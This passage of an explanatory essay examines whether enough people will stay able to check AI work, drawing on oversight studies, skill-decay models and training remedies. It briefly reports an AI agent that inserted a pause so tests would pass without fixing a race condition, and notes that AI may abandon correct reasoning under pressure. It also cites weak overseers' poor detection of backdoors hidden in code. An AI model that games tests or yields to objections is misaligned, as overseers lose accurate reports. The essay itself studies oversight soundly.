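AI can also help people who have some of the skill. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, describes a model trained to criticise AI-written code. Graders preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases with naturally occurring errors, and it caught more bugs than the reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their useful contribution in this experiment was dismissing false alarms.

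It is less clear how well such methods work when the overseer is much weaker than the model it supervises. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models supervise stronger ones in several games. They measured the gap between the models in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. With a 400-point gap, the better chess player can expect to score about 91 per cent. At that gap, the weaker overseer succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debates, but only about 10 per cent of the time when it had to detect a backdoor hidden in code.

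These experiments used models that are now old, and both critics and the models they criticise have improved since. The result for hidden backdoors is the most relevant to a reviewer of AI-written software and the least reassuring. It also suggests that expertise would keep some value as AI help improves, because a better-trained judge starts with a smaller gap to close.

### More to check than people can read

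Even competent reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid did not rise.

This is evidence against the fear that more AI-written code means worse code. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a change with an unnoticed security flaw counts as a success. And even if the share of changes undone stays the same, the number of bad changes grows with the total. At 2%, a team that goes from making 100 changes to 200 has 4 to find and undo instead of 2.

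*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that use AI to do AI research, and defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, time and tools available, is separate, because a company can have the people and decide not to use them.

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 hours of expert checking a week. Its staff could provide 80 hours but, because of deadlines, provide only 50, leaving a gap of 50 hours. Then AI doubles the number of experiments, so the laboratory needs 200 hours of checking. A new tool also lets each person check twice as much in an hour, which raises capacity to the equivalent of 160 hours at the old rate. If staff still spend the same share of that capacity on checking, they provide the equivalent of 100 hours, and the gap grows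 to 100 hours even though each person checks twice as fast.

The gap need not grow. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human researchers would not tolerate. AI could also free researchers from routine work, giving them more time to check things, or it could make fewer errors than they do. But a company might instead employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that would let them spot a mistake. Companies have published little about any of this, so Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure it. Their estimates of how much oversight is needed would themselves depend on experts judging how much checking an experiment deserves.

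### Will today's juniors be ready in time?

The most serious objection to worrying about juniors is that if a beginner needs five or ten years to become an expert, AI may by then be too advanced for her to judge.

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The trend can't credibly be extrapolated five years to late 2031, when horizons would be about 100,000 times longer and AI could do tasks that would take one person more than a thousand years of full-time work. But even at the slower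 seven-month doubling time METR measured earlier, horizons would reach about five working years by then, which is as long as the beginner had spent learning.

The error bars on these figures are wide, and METR (2026) itself warns that a time horizon is not the length of time a model can work unsupervised. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves more than twice as long or less than half as long.

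A bigger objection is that results on tidy test problems may not carry over to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 40 is a delay of only about 19 months. Naam's more important claim is that horizons for real work are also growing more slowly, which would give juniors much more time to develop expertise if it continued.

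Other forecasters think they have almost none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it used to be, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Partly because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that during 2027 a company will probably be able to build AI researchers that it would choose over the best human team working without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

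If they are right, the payments engineer's education will make little difference during the most dangerous period, because today's senior staff will be overseeing AI in 2027 and 2028. Their skills may decline and they may tire, and spending money to prevent this would do more for safety than spending it on training beginners. Training juniors matters for oversight mainly if progress is slower or less even than predicted, and in the 2030s there are still many kinds of work in which AI is useful but sometimes wrong and experts can judge its output.

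The patchy future seems likely enough to plan for. AI outscored the specialists on GPQA within about a year of the test's release, yet three years after the release the best models still could not meet Epoch's standard for ordinary research tasks. Medicine, law and engineering also involve much tacit knowledge and much work that can't be checked against a known answer. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that governments won't slow AI development. If governments did, they would need experts for longer.

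### If experts can no longer judge the work

Even if AI's work in some field becomes too advanced for people to judge, they could still decide what the system is for and which risks to accept. They could also check a specification without following the work behind it, as mathematicians can check the statement of a theorem in Lean without following its proof.

Another option is to watch outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes overseeing single outputs as they appear from overseeing a system's combined results over days or weeks, and warns that the first may be infeasible when many agents work together. Suppose a hospital's AI clears 1,000 patients of heart disease and 30 of them have heart attacks within a year. The hospital learns that something is wrong even if no cardiologist could have faulted any single decision.

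Watching outcomes works only when harm shows up soon and is small enough to survive. It would be a very bad way to find out whether a new model can be trusted to supervise its successor. It also still requires some expertise. A clerk can count the heart attacks, but only someone who knows heart disease can judge whether 30 is too many for patients like these, or notice that people who died at home weren't counted.

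## How fast could human checking ability run down?

In an invented example, a country has 1,000 heart specialists who can tell when an AI's diagnosis is wrong. Each year 5 per cent of them retire or leave, and 50 newly trained specialists replace them. Training takes eight years.

If hospitals halve the intake of trainees to 25 a year, the number of specialists stays the same for eight years, because everyone who finishes training in that time started before the cut. After that, 25 arrive each year while, at first, about 50 leave. Ten years into this decline, about 800 specialists remain, and the number keeps falling towards 500, where arrivals and departures balance again.

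Suppose the hospitals notice the shortage in year 10 and restore the intake immediately:

| Years after the cut | Specialists if intake stays at 25 | Specialists if intake returns to 50 in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 951 | 951 |
| 18 | 799 | 799 |
| 28 | 679 | 880 |
| 38 | 607 | 928 |

Restoring the intake makes no difference until year 18, and twenty years after that the country is still 72 short of its original 1,000 specialists. To get back to 1,000 by year 23, it would need about 84 new specialists a year starting in year 18. That means training about 675 people at a time instead of 400, with fewer specialists to teach them.

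Halving the intake is a severe cut. If the intake fell by only 11 per cent, as young Americans' employment did in the occupations most exposed to AI, 956 specialists would remain in year 18 and the number would settle at 890.

The example also treats all specialists as equally skilled for as long as they stay. But a specialist who stops reading scans because an AI reads them may get worse at it long before she retires.

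### What builds expertise and what wears it away

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe expertise as a stock that people build through study and practice and gradually lose. With simpler letters, their equation is:

yearly change in S = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

S is the stock of human experience. E is the time people spend on education, W the time on routine real work, and P the time on simulated practice. σ is the fidelity of the simulation, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). γ is how much theory matters compared with practice, δ is how readily people turn theory and practice into expertise, and d is the share of expertise that decays each year.

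Suppose a trainee studies for 10 hours a week and works for 30, in a trade that people learn mostly by doing (γ = 0.3). If AI takes over half of her work, she builds expertise 38 per cent more slowly. Doubling her study time would still leave her 24 per cent slower than before. If she instead spends the 15 lost hours on a simulator with a fidelity of 0.6, she is only 14 per cent slower. Without any practice, on the job or in a simulator, she gains no expertise, however much she studies. I chose these values to illustrate the equation, which is itself theoretical.

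Catalini and colleagues call the resulting danger the "Missing Junior Loop". When AI can do routine work more cheaply than beginners, companies push W towards zero. Expertise then decays faster than people rebuild it, unless someone pays for simulated practice. That cost is new, because juniors used to practise while doing paid work.

The equation describes juniors losing work much better than it describes them asking AI instead of senior colleagues. Catalini and colleagues write that juniors who work beside experts learn which details to ignore, but the equation counts only hours. A junior who writes all her own code and takes every question to AI therefore counts the same as one who sits next to a senior engineer. The equation also has no training delay, so expertise starts to fall as soon as practice does. And because σ can't exceed 1, an hour on a simulator never counts for more than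 an hour of real work, although the same paper suggests that AI-built simulations could be far more efficient than learning on the job.

Their "Codifier's Curse" concerns today's experts. When a senior corrects an AI's work, the company can record the correction and use it to train the next version. If the payments engineer's senior colleague tells the AI never to resend payments around midnight, the next version may follow that rule without being told, and the company would then need him a little less. Refusing to help wouldn't protect him for long if another expert would sell the company the same knowledge.

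This partly helps oversight, because an AI that has learned the midnight rule makes one fewer kind of mistake. But experts may leave as this work disappears, and then nobody would be left to recognise the next unfamiliar error.

Checks also cost more when reviewers have less experience. Catalini and colleagues model the cost of a check as the expert's pay, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work was right and divided by the expert's experience. That time is milliseconds for a typing error that stops a program from running, but years for an investment in a start-up. Suppose a check costs $500 and a company will pay up to $800. If its reviewers have half the experience but the same pay, the check costs $1,000 and the company skips it, so checking can stop well before the experts run out.

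Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, makes a similar argument and cites a report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained made-up references that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers surely knew how to look up a reference, but checking every one takes time, so they more likely lacked time than skill.

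### A company that runs short of seniors

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, estimates the timing of the decline by modelling a company with juniors and seniors. In the model, juniors become seniors only by practising without AI on work that AI doesn't yet cover. A "pipeline index" compares the amount of this practice with its level in November 2022. In the main scenario, by 2035 the company has 96 per cent as many juniors as in 2022, they do 43 per cent of their work without AI, and the amount of work that AI doesn't cover is 87 per cent of its 2022 level. Multiplying the three gives an index of 0.36, so the company produces new seniors at about a third of the 2022 rate.

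If the company had ten seniors in 2022, one retired every two years and a junior took that person's place. By 2035 it has 6.8 seniors, and one retires about every three years, but a junior becomes a senior only every five or six years.

The shortage appears late, but for a different reason than in the heart specialist example. AI makes seniors more productive, so at first the company has more of them than it needs and lets some go. It doesn't have too few until 2032. Some of the people it let go would probably have covered the gap.

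Replacing them also takes longer now. The average junior's skill falls from 0.73 of the maximum to 0.39, and a senior needs 0.9. If unaided practice closes the gap to the maximum at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, an average junior needs 5 × ln(0.61/0.10) = 9.0 years of it to become a senior, up from 4.9 years in 2022.

The dates vary greatly with the assumptions:

| Scenario | Pipeline index in 2035 | Number of seniors halves | Share of work lost in 2050 |
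|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.36 | 2051 | 9% |
| More capable AI | 0.11 | 2039 | 20% |
| AI agents to which juniors hand over everything | 0.00 | 2035 | 26% |
| Managers who plan ten years ahead instead of three | 0.48 | Not by 2052 | 6% |
| Juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work without AI | 0.59 | Not by 2052 | 5% |

In the last scenario, which Catrinescu calls "frontier apprenticeship", the number of seniors stays close to what the company needs, but juniors do the hard work less well, so the company loses about 4 per cent of its output each year.

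Almost all of the fall in the main scenario's index comes from juniors handing work to AI. If they handed over none, the index would be 0.98. The result therefore depends on the assumption that work done with AI teaches juniors nothing that would help them become seniors. That assumption is probably too pessimistic for some uses of AI, since the Turkish pupils with the hint-giving tutor did about as well on their exam as those without AI. If half of the AI-assisted work counted as practice, the index would be about 0.6. Catrinescu accepts that leaving out such practice is a modelling choice and that its value is an open question.

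Many of the other inputs are assumptions too, including the 5 per cent retirement rate, the skill a senior needs and how quickly AI learns to cover new tasks. Catrinescu based the productivity gains on experiments, setting the gain for juniors at 49 per cent, within the experiments' range of 34 to 55 per cent. The model also fits recent data on seniors poorly. In the model, the number of seniors falls by 7 to 14 per cent by mid-2026, while payroll data show experienced workers' employment flat or rising in the same occupations. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to companies holding on to staff.

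### Why a better check can leave people less able to check

People can also lose the ability to check work even if no one leaves the organisation. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study verification capacity, the ability of the available people to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. They imagine an organisation whose staff use an automated checker to help review software changes. If the checker breaks down, or the software changes in a way the checker can't handle, the staff have to find the errors themselves.

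The staff and the checker both provide evidence about whether a change contains an error, so the more the checker provides, the less a gain in human skill adds. With the values in Gan and Gan's illustration, one more unit of skill lets a barely trained team catch about 100 more errors in every 1,000 if its checker is weak, but only about two more if its checker is strong. Practice costs the same in both cases, so the organisation with the strong checker has much less reason to pay for it.

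Gan and Gan simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each checker works for a long time and then fails:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
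| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These are simulation results, and Gan and Gan describe the values behind them as "illustrative, not estimated". They assume, for example, that people lose 15 per cent of their capability each period without practice or training. A period could be a month or a year, so readers can't use the table to work out how long a real organisation would be in danger.

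The organisation with the strong checker bears the full cost of every missed error and knows that skills will fade, so it isn't being careless. Over the long run it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. That makes the strong checker a good choice for a company that checks invoices for misprints, but a bad one where a single missed error could do irreversible damage or where an attacker can choose the moment. An attacker would strike when the checker had just failed after working for a long time, because the organisation then misses 78.5 per cent of errors.

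In the illustration, the organisation with the strong checker could prevent the worst of this by making sure it could catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed. This would raise its costs by only about 15 per cent, leaving them about a third lower than with the medium checker. It could also tolerate more false alarms during a failure. If staff wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound changes instead of 5 per cent, they catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 per cent, but they delay a lot of good work.

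An organisation that bears only part of the harm has less reason to maintain skill. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent if it bore all the harm. The employer who gains little from an engineer's ability to protect customers' card details has the same weak incentive.

A better checker does not necessarily have this effect. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, and good training could replace the lost practice. The fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres fits the theory, but something other than lost skill may have caused it.

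### How large a reserve is enough?

Retraining staff after the checker fails won't help with decisions they have to make before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan work out how much capability an organisation needs before the failure. Suppose it needs a capability of 1, loses 10 per cent each period, and can't benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If it starts with exactly 1, it has only 0.729 after three periods, the last point before the training helps. To have 1 left by then, it must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372, or about 37 per cent more than it needs.

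The 10 per cent loss and the four-period delay are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that no earlier trainees are about to finish, that staff don't regain skill by checking without the tool, and that the failure continues at least until the last of those decisions. An organisation that can safely stop work until the checker is running again may need no reserve.

By the same arithmetic, if the country had no heart specialists in training, it would have to start with 1,000/0.95⁷, or about 1,430, to keep at least 1,000 throughout the eight years before new trainees could finish. If 25 people were already due to finish each year, it would have to start with about 1,220.

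Average reliability is a poor guide to the reserve an organisation needs. A checker that fails on 73 separate days a year is unavailable for the same total time as one that fails for 73 days in a row, but in the second case staff need to keep up their unaided performance for much longer at a stretch.

### Testing people with planted errors

An organisation can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in already verified work, mixing it with sound work, and testing how well staff find the errors with and without the checker. The test must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

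They combine the two results in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A team that catches 50 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound work scores 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. If it catches 91.1 per cent with the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, it scores 2.993. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared scores of independent sources of evidence add up. The squares here are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25. To catch 90 per cent of errors without the checker, the team would need a squared score of 8.56, about three times its current 2.71.

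The organisation should also test the checker alone. If it scores 6.25 by itself but adds only 4 to the team's result, staff may be trusting it when they shouldn't, or relying on the same evidence it uses. A fall in the checker's own score on recent work would show that it had stopped working properly, even if nobody had noticed.

Repeating the test would show how quickly staff lose skill, but small tests are too imprecise to detect gradual losses. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to distinguish 2.71 from 8.56, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 that Gan and Gan's illustration implies for a single period. The results also apply only to the kinds of error planted in the test.

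### How many people evaluate AI?

No one seems to have counted everyone who evaluates AI professionally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the outside evaluators of the most advanced models as a small number of private groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025 METR had roughly 30 staff and Apollo about 20. Around 600 people worked on technical AI safety worldwide, by a rough count that misses many academics.

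That number had been growing by about a fifth a year, so this group of overseers is not shrinking. But at that rate it doubles in less than four years, so at least half of its members have been in the field for less than four years. Many of these newer members may have brought experience from elsewhere.

People in AI safety report a shortage of senior researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors and so hired mainly people who needed little supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, found plenty of young researchers but too few seniors to mentor them. Both sources rely largely on the impressions of people in the field, and neither measures the size of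 the shortage.

The organisations that MATS Research interviewed also expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, as AI takes over more of that work. If they stop hiring these juniors, they will have fewer people to promote into the roles they already struggle to fill.

Hiring many less experienced people may not help with the hardest evaluations. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that very few people can write test questions that still separate the best models, because this takes deep knowledge of both the subject and how AI fails. Ten thousand less expert people couldn't replace a hundred of the most expert, because they would mostly write questions that all the best models can answer. These numbers are illustrative, but academic conference records show a similar difference between adding reviewers and adding senior judges.

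Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR rose from 7,262 to 11,603, according to figures Gan and Gan collected. The number of reviewers more than doubled, from 8,950 to 18,325, in the first year of a rule requiring authors to help review. The rule did not cover area chairs, the more senior researchers who weigh conflicting reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Their number rose only from 624 to 823, so each had about 14 papers to judge, up from fewer than 12.

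## What can keep enough people able to check AI?

ICLR more than doubled its reviewers in a year by making authors help, but no rule could have produced experienced area chairs that quickly. Most ways to keep enough people able to check AI have to start years before a shortage appears. They also act on different links in the chain, and some would leave juniors with even less contact with senior colleagues:

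| Remedy | What it could prevent | Effect on contact with seniors |
|---|---|---|
| AI tutors that withhold answers | Fewer juniors becoming experts | Replaces it |
| Attempting a problem before asking AI | Fewer juniors becoming experts | None, unless a senior sees the attempt |
| Protected time for questions | Questions moving to AI | Restores it |
| Seniors reading juniors' prompts | Less tacit knowledge passing on | Restores some |
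| Work reserved for beginners | Fewer juniors becoming experts | Restores it if a senior reviews the work |
| A trained mentor for every few juniors | All of the above | Restores it |
| Rules that require recent practice | Too few people able to judge AI | Little |
| Simulators | Fewer experts, and experts losing skill | Replaces some |
| Subsidies and taxes | Fewer juniors becoming experts | Depends on the employer |
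| Public training for evaluators | Too few people able to judge AI | Restores it if the money also pays for mentors |

### Tools that hold back the answer

AI companies have added "learning modes" to their chatbots. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of the full answer, while Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks the user's understanding. When the paper came out in October 2025, nobody had systematically tested these modes in live classrooms. The best reason to expect them to help is still the Turkish experiment, in which pupils with a hint-giving tutor avoided the loss that came with an ordinary chatbot. But the researchers chose the tool for those pupils, whereas a junior with a deadline can switch back to the ordinary mode.

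She can also attempt the problem before asking any chatbot. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gives a reason to change what people do during a task instead of relying on revision afterwards. Students with AI did better on a programming task but scored 41 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 53 per cent for students without it. The gap was about the same two days later, so the AI users seem to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. About 41 per cent of the AI users couldn't recall any of the code they had submitted.

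Trying to answer a question before asking AI takes a few minutes and needs no new software. If the payments engineer had first written down why she thought the check rejected her code, she would have written that the bank never received the request. The AI could then have corrected her, and so could her senior colleague if she had attached the note to her code. Kapur's studies of productive failure support trying first, but in them a teacher set the problem and gave the explanation, while a junior at work has to make herself try.

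AI feedback may also need some effort from the learner before it helps. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised therapy conversations over five weeks, and the researchers varied what the students did after each conversation. AI feedback combined with reflection on individual things they had said raised their ratings of the practice's usefulness by 1.29 points on a seven-point scale, while AI feedback with a general reflection on the session made almost no difference. These ratings are students' opinions from 91 practice sessions, and people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

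Better AI tutors could also give juniors even less reason to ask senior colleagues, because the AI's explanations would be patient and accurate. A junior might then become a better programmer without learning her team's unwritten rules.

### Bringing seniors back in

The simplest way to restore contact between juniors and seniors is to schedule it. Scheduled contact produced lasting gains in Sandvik's call-centre experiment, but the agents had time to spare. A senior engineer who spends an hour a week with each of four juniors gives up a tenth of a 40-hour week. Juniors could use the hour to discuss AI answers they weren't sure about, which would also show the senior what they had been asking AI.

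Seniors could review juniors' prompts directly, as Feng and colleagues propose. At 12 minutes per junior, as in their study, reviewing five juniors each week would take an hour. But juniors who think their prompts will count against them may stop asking revealing questions, or ask them on a private account. Similarly, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand because the airline's data monitoring might flag their deviations. Prompt reviews would probably work better if managers kept them out of performance appraisals.

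Neither of these helps a junior who has no real work to ask about. Companies can reserve some tasks for beginners, as the Korean developer's team does by leaving them missing full stops to fix. Suppose AI could fix a bug in ten minutes and the payments engineer would need a day. At $120,000 a year, that day costs her company about $460, so reserving thirty bugs a year costs about $14,000. That is worth paying if the bugs teach her why systems fail, but not if they are only spelling mistakes. The evidence from robotic surgery shows the harm of taking work away, but not which tasks a company should give back.

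### The preceptor proposal

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman propose combining several of these remedies. They want companies to keep hiring beginners and assign them to "preceptors", senior engineers trained to teach. The idea comes from nursing, as LeadDev notes.

Russinovich and Hanselman base their argument partly on mistakes they have seen AI agents make. In one case, a program crashed because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. The agent inserted a short pause, which can make the crash rare enough for the program to pass its tests but doesn't remove the fault. When an engineer challenged the agent, it admitted that its reasoning was flawed. But they warn that AI may also abandon correct reasoning when a user objects. A junior therefore can't find out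 who is right by arguing with the agent, and needs to understand how the operations interact.

Each preceptor would take three to five juniors for at least a year on a real product team, whereas a traditional team may have about ten juniors per technical lead. The juniors would prompt, debug and review alongside their preceptor. Their coding assistant would have a beginner's mode that coaches them before it writes code, quizzes them on important decisions and tracks their weaknesses. Preceptors could read the chat logs to see where a junior needed help.

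This design would address the first three links, because juniors would get real work and regular contact with someone who can see what they ask AI. But Russinovich and Hanselman report no trial of it, and they expect the juniors to reduce a team's capacity at first.

Employing the juniors may cost more than the seniors' time spent teaching them. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers, loses five a year, and expects half of its juniors to stay long enough to become seniors. It needs to hire ten juniors a year to replace the seniors it loses. If each junior spends one year with a preceptor, the company needs only two to four preceptors at a time. But if each junior costs $100,000 a year more than an AI tool that does the same work, as in the earlier example, the first-year group alone costs an extra $1 million. Even with good teaching, a company whose juniors often leave for competitors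 would struggle to justify that expense.

### Announcements and results

Some employers say they are hiring more beginners. In February 2026, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. IBM quotes her as saying that without these people there would be no pipeline in three to five years. Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) reports that she thinks AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so the company has to rewrite them. TechRadar's *IBM says it will actually start hiring entry-level human workers* reports that Dropbox is also expanding its internship and graduate programmes.

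Results are much harder to find. IBM declined to give hiring figures, according to The Edge Singapore, so outsiders can't tell whether it is tripling a few hundred jobs or several thousand. Fortune reported in June that IBM still said it was tripling its hiring.

Even a confirmed increase in IBM's junior hiring would not show that the new juniors were learning to judge AI's work. Fortune describes redesigned roles in which AI automates repetitive tasks and junior developers use it to write, test and document code. This could give juniors more interesting problems or take away the tasks they used to learn from. IBM could check whether its new developers are learning to judge code by testing them on faulty code after a year, with and without AI.

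### Rules that require recent practice

Professions can also require people to keep practising. *Subpart F—Licenses* of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires operators at nuclear power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to the job.

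Nuclear plant operators can't preserve every skill just by working shifts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts operators as active if they carry out the duties of a licensed position on the crew, which on a quiet shift might mean mostly watching. They therefore also have to pass a practical test every year and a written exam in each training cycle of up to two years. Where the equipment exists, they practise controlling steam generators or their water supply by hand every year, and rehearse coolant leaks and power failures. Every two years they rehearse the failure of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can do much of this on a simulator that closely resembles their own plant.

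The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) that it was revising its licensing rules, but these requirements were still in force in August. The rules show that an industry can make regular practice without automation a condition of doing the job, but they aren't evidence that operators would be worse without such rules.

The equivalent rule for airline pilots is narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires pilots to have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three of each under a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The rule doesn't count time spent flying by hand, so it leaves out most of a flight.

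*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had no way to find out how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that automation was on for 90 per cent of flying time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

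Tests did not always show how well pilots could fly by hand. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded. The airlines could not rely on pilots' own accounts either. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots had to fly with only basic instruments, their average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the FAA's standard of 4.

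Since the audit, airlines have had to add more manual flying to simulator training, and the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends ways to maintain manual skills. Even so, in the survey that Halldale describes, 30 per cent of just over 20 airlines admitted that they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly manually. One respondent said that less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones, even though they need more practice.

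The length of a break may also be a poor predictor of how much skill someone has lost. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* compared 24 pilots in a simulator, some current and others who had not flown for up to two years. Those who had been away for at least a year gathered and combined information slightly less often, but time away did not fully explain the losses. With eight pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed other differences.

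Hospitals could adopt a rule closer to the nuclear one. A radiologist might have to read 50 scans a quarter without AI and pass an annual test that includes scans the AI gets wrong. To protect patients, the AI could check the 50 scans afterwards. The test matters most, because an organisation can't tell whether its staff have the skill to take over from a failed automated checker until it tests them without it.

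Such a rule would mainly protect today's experts from losing their skills. It would help juniors only if they had to pass an unaided test to first qualify and someone had taught them enough to pass it.

### Simulators and planted errors

Simulators can replace some of the practice that AI removes. *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) combined 14 studies of 633 medical students and doctors in training. The learners used simulators for deliberate practice, repeating a well-defined task with feedback and correcting their errors. All 14 studies favoured simulation, and the combined effect was large (a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no effect). In one trial, researchers scored the trainees during real gallbladder operations.

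Four of the studies compared trainees only with their own earlier performance, so they can't show that simulation beats ordinary training. In most of the 14, trainees also had to keep practising until they reached a set standard, and some of the benefit may have come from that requirement instead of the simulator. The studies mostly covered procedures, such as inserting a catheter. McGaghie and colleagues say it is not known whether the method suits medical decision-making or judgement under pressure, which are closer to what an overseer of AI does.

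A newer review reaches a more cautious conclusion from similar results. In *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing*, Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues (2026) found 42 studies, all of which reported that simulation did at least as well as teaching with patients. Simulation's average advantage was large, but small studies with disappointing results may be missing. The reviewers conclude only that simulation "may be as good as" patient-based teaching, and call for studies that measure what happens to patients.

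Simulator time also doesn't guarantee useful practice. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* concludes that the quality of practice matters more than the quantity, and emphasises clear standards and focused feedback. Experts have to set those standards and often give the feedback, so simulators still take up their time.

A simulator that trains people to oversee AI would have to include AI that is sometimes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this for doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They would assess the patient before seeing the AI's advice, and train on cases in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong. No trial backs this recommendation.

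The mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews suggests that such training should include a run of correct AI output before any errors appear. The first ten AI suggestions shown to the radiologists were all correct, to establish trust, and wrong ones appeared only after that. An engineer who has approved good AI-written code for months is in a similar position. If every training session is full of errors, she will be suspicious throughout, but she may not stay that way during an ordinary week.

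Predictable drills can fail for the same reason. The 2016 aviation audit cites a NASA study that tested pilots on emergencies both as airlines usually rehearse them and without the usual warning. The study found that practised responses might not carry over to real flights. Planted errors would therefore need to vary in kind and appear in normal work, as Gan and Gan propose for their tests.

Trainees could also learn when to ask for help. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* measured whether clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit rejected unsafe AI advice or, when appropriate, asked a senior for help. A junior doctor can prevent harm without knowing the right dose if she notices that the AI's dose looks wrong and has someone to call. This is easier for a beginner than judging the AI alone, but it works only while hospitals still have seniors who can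 answer.

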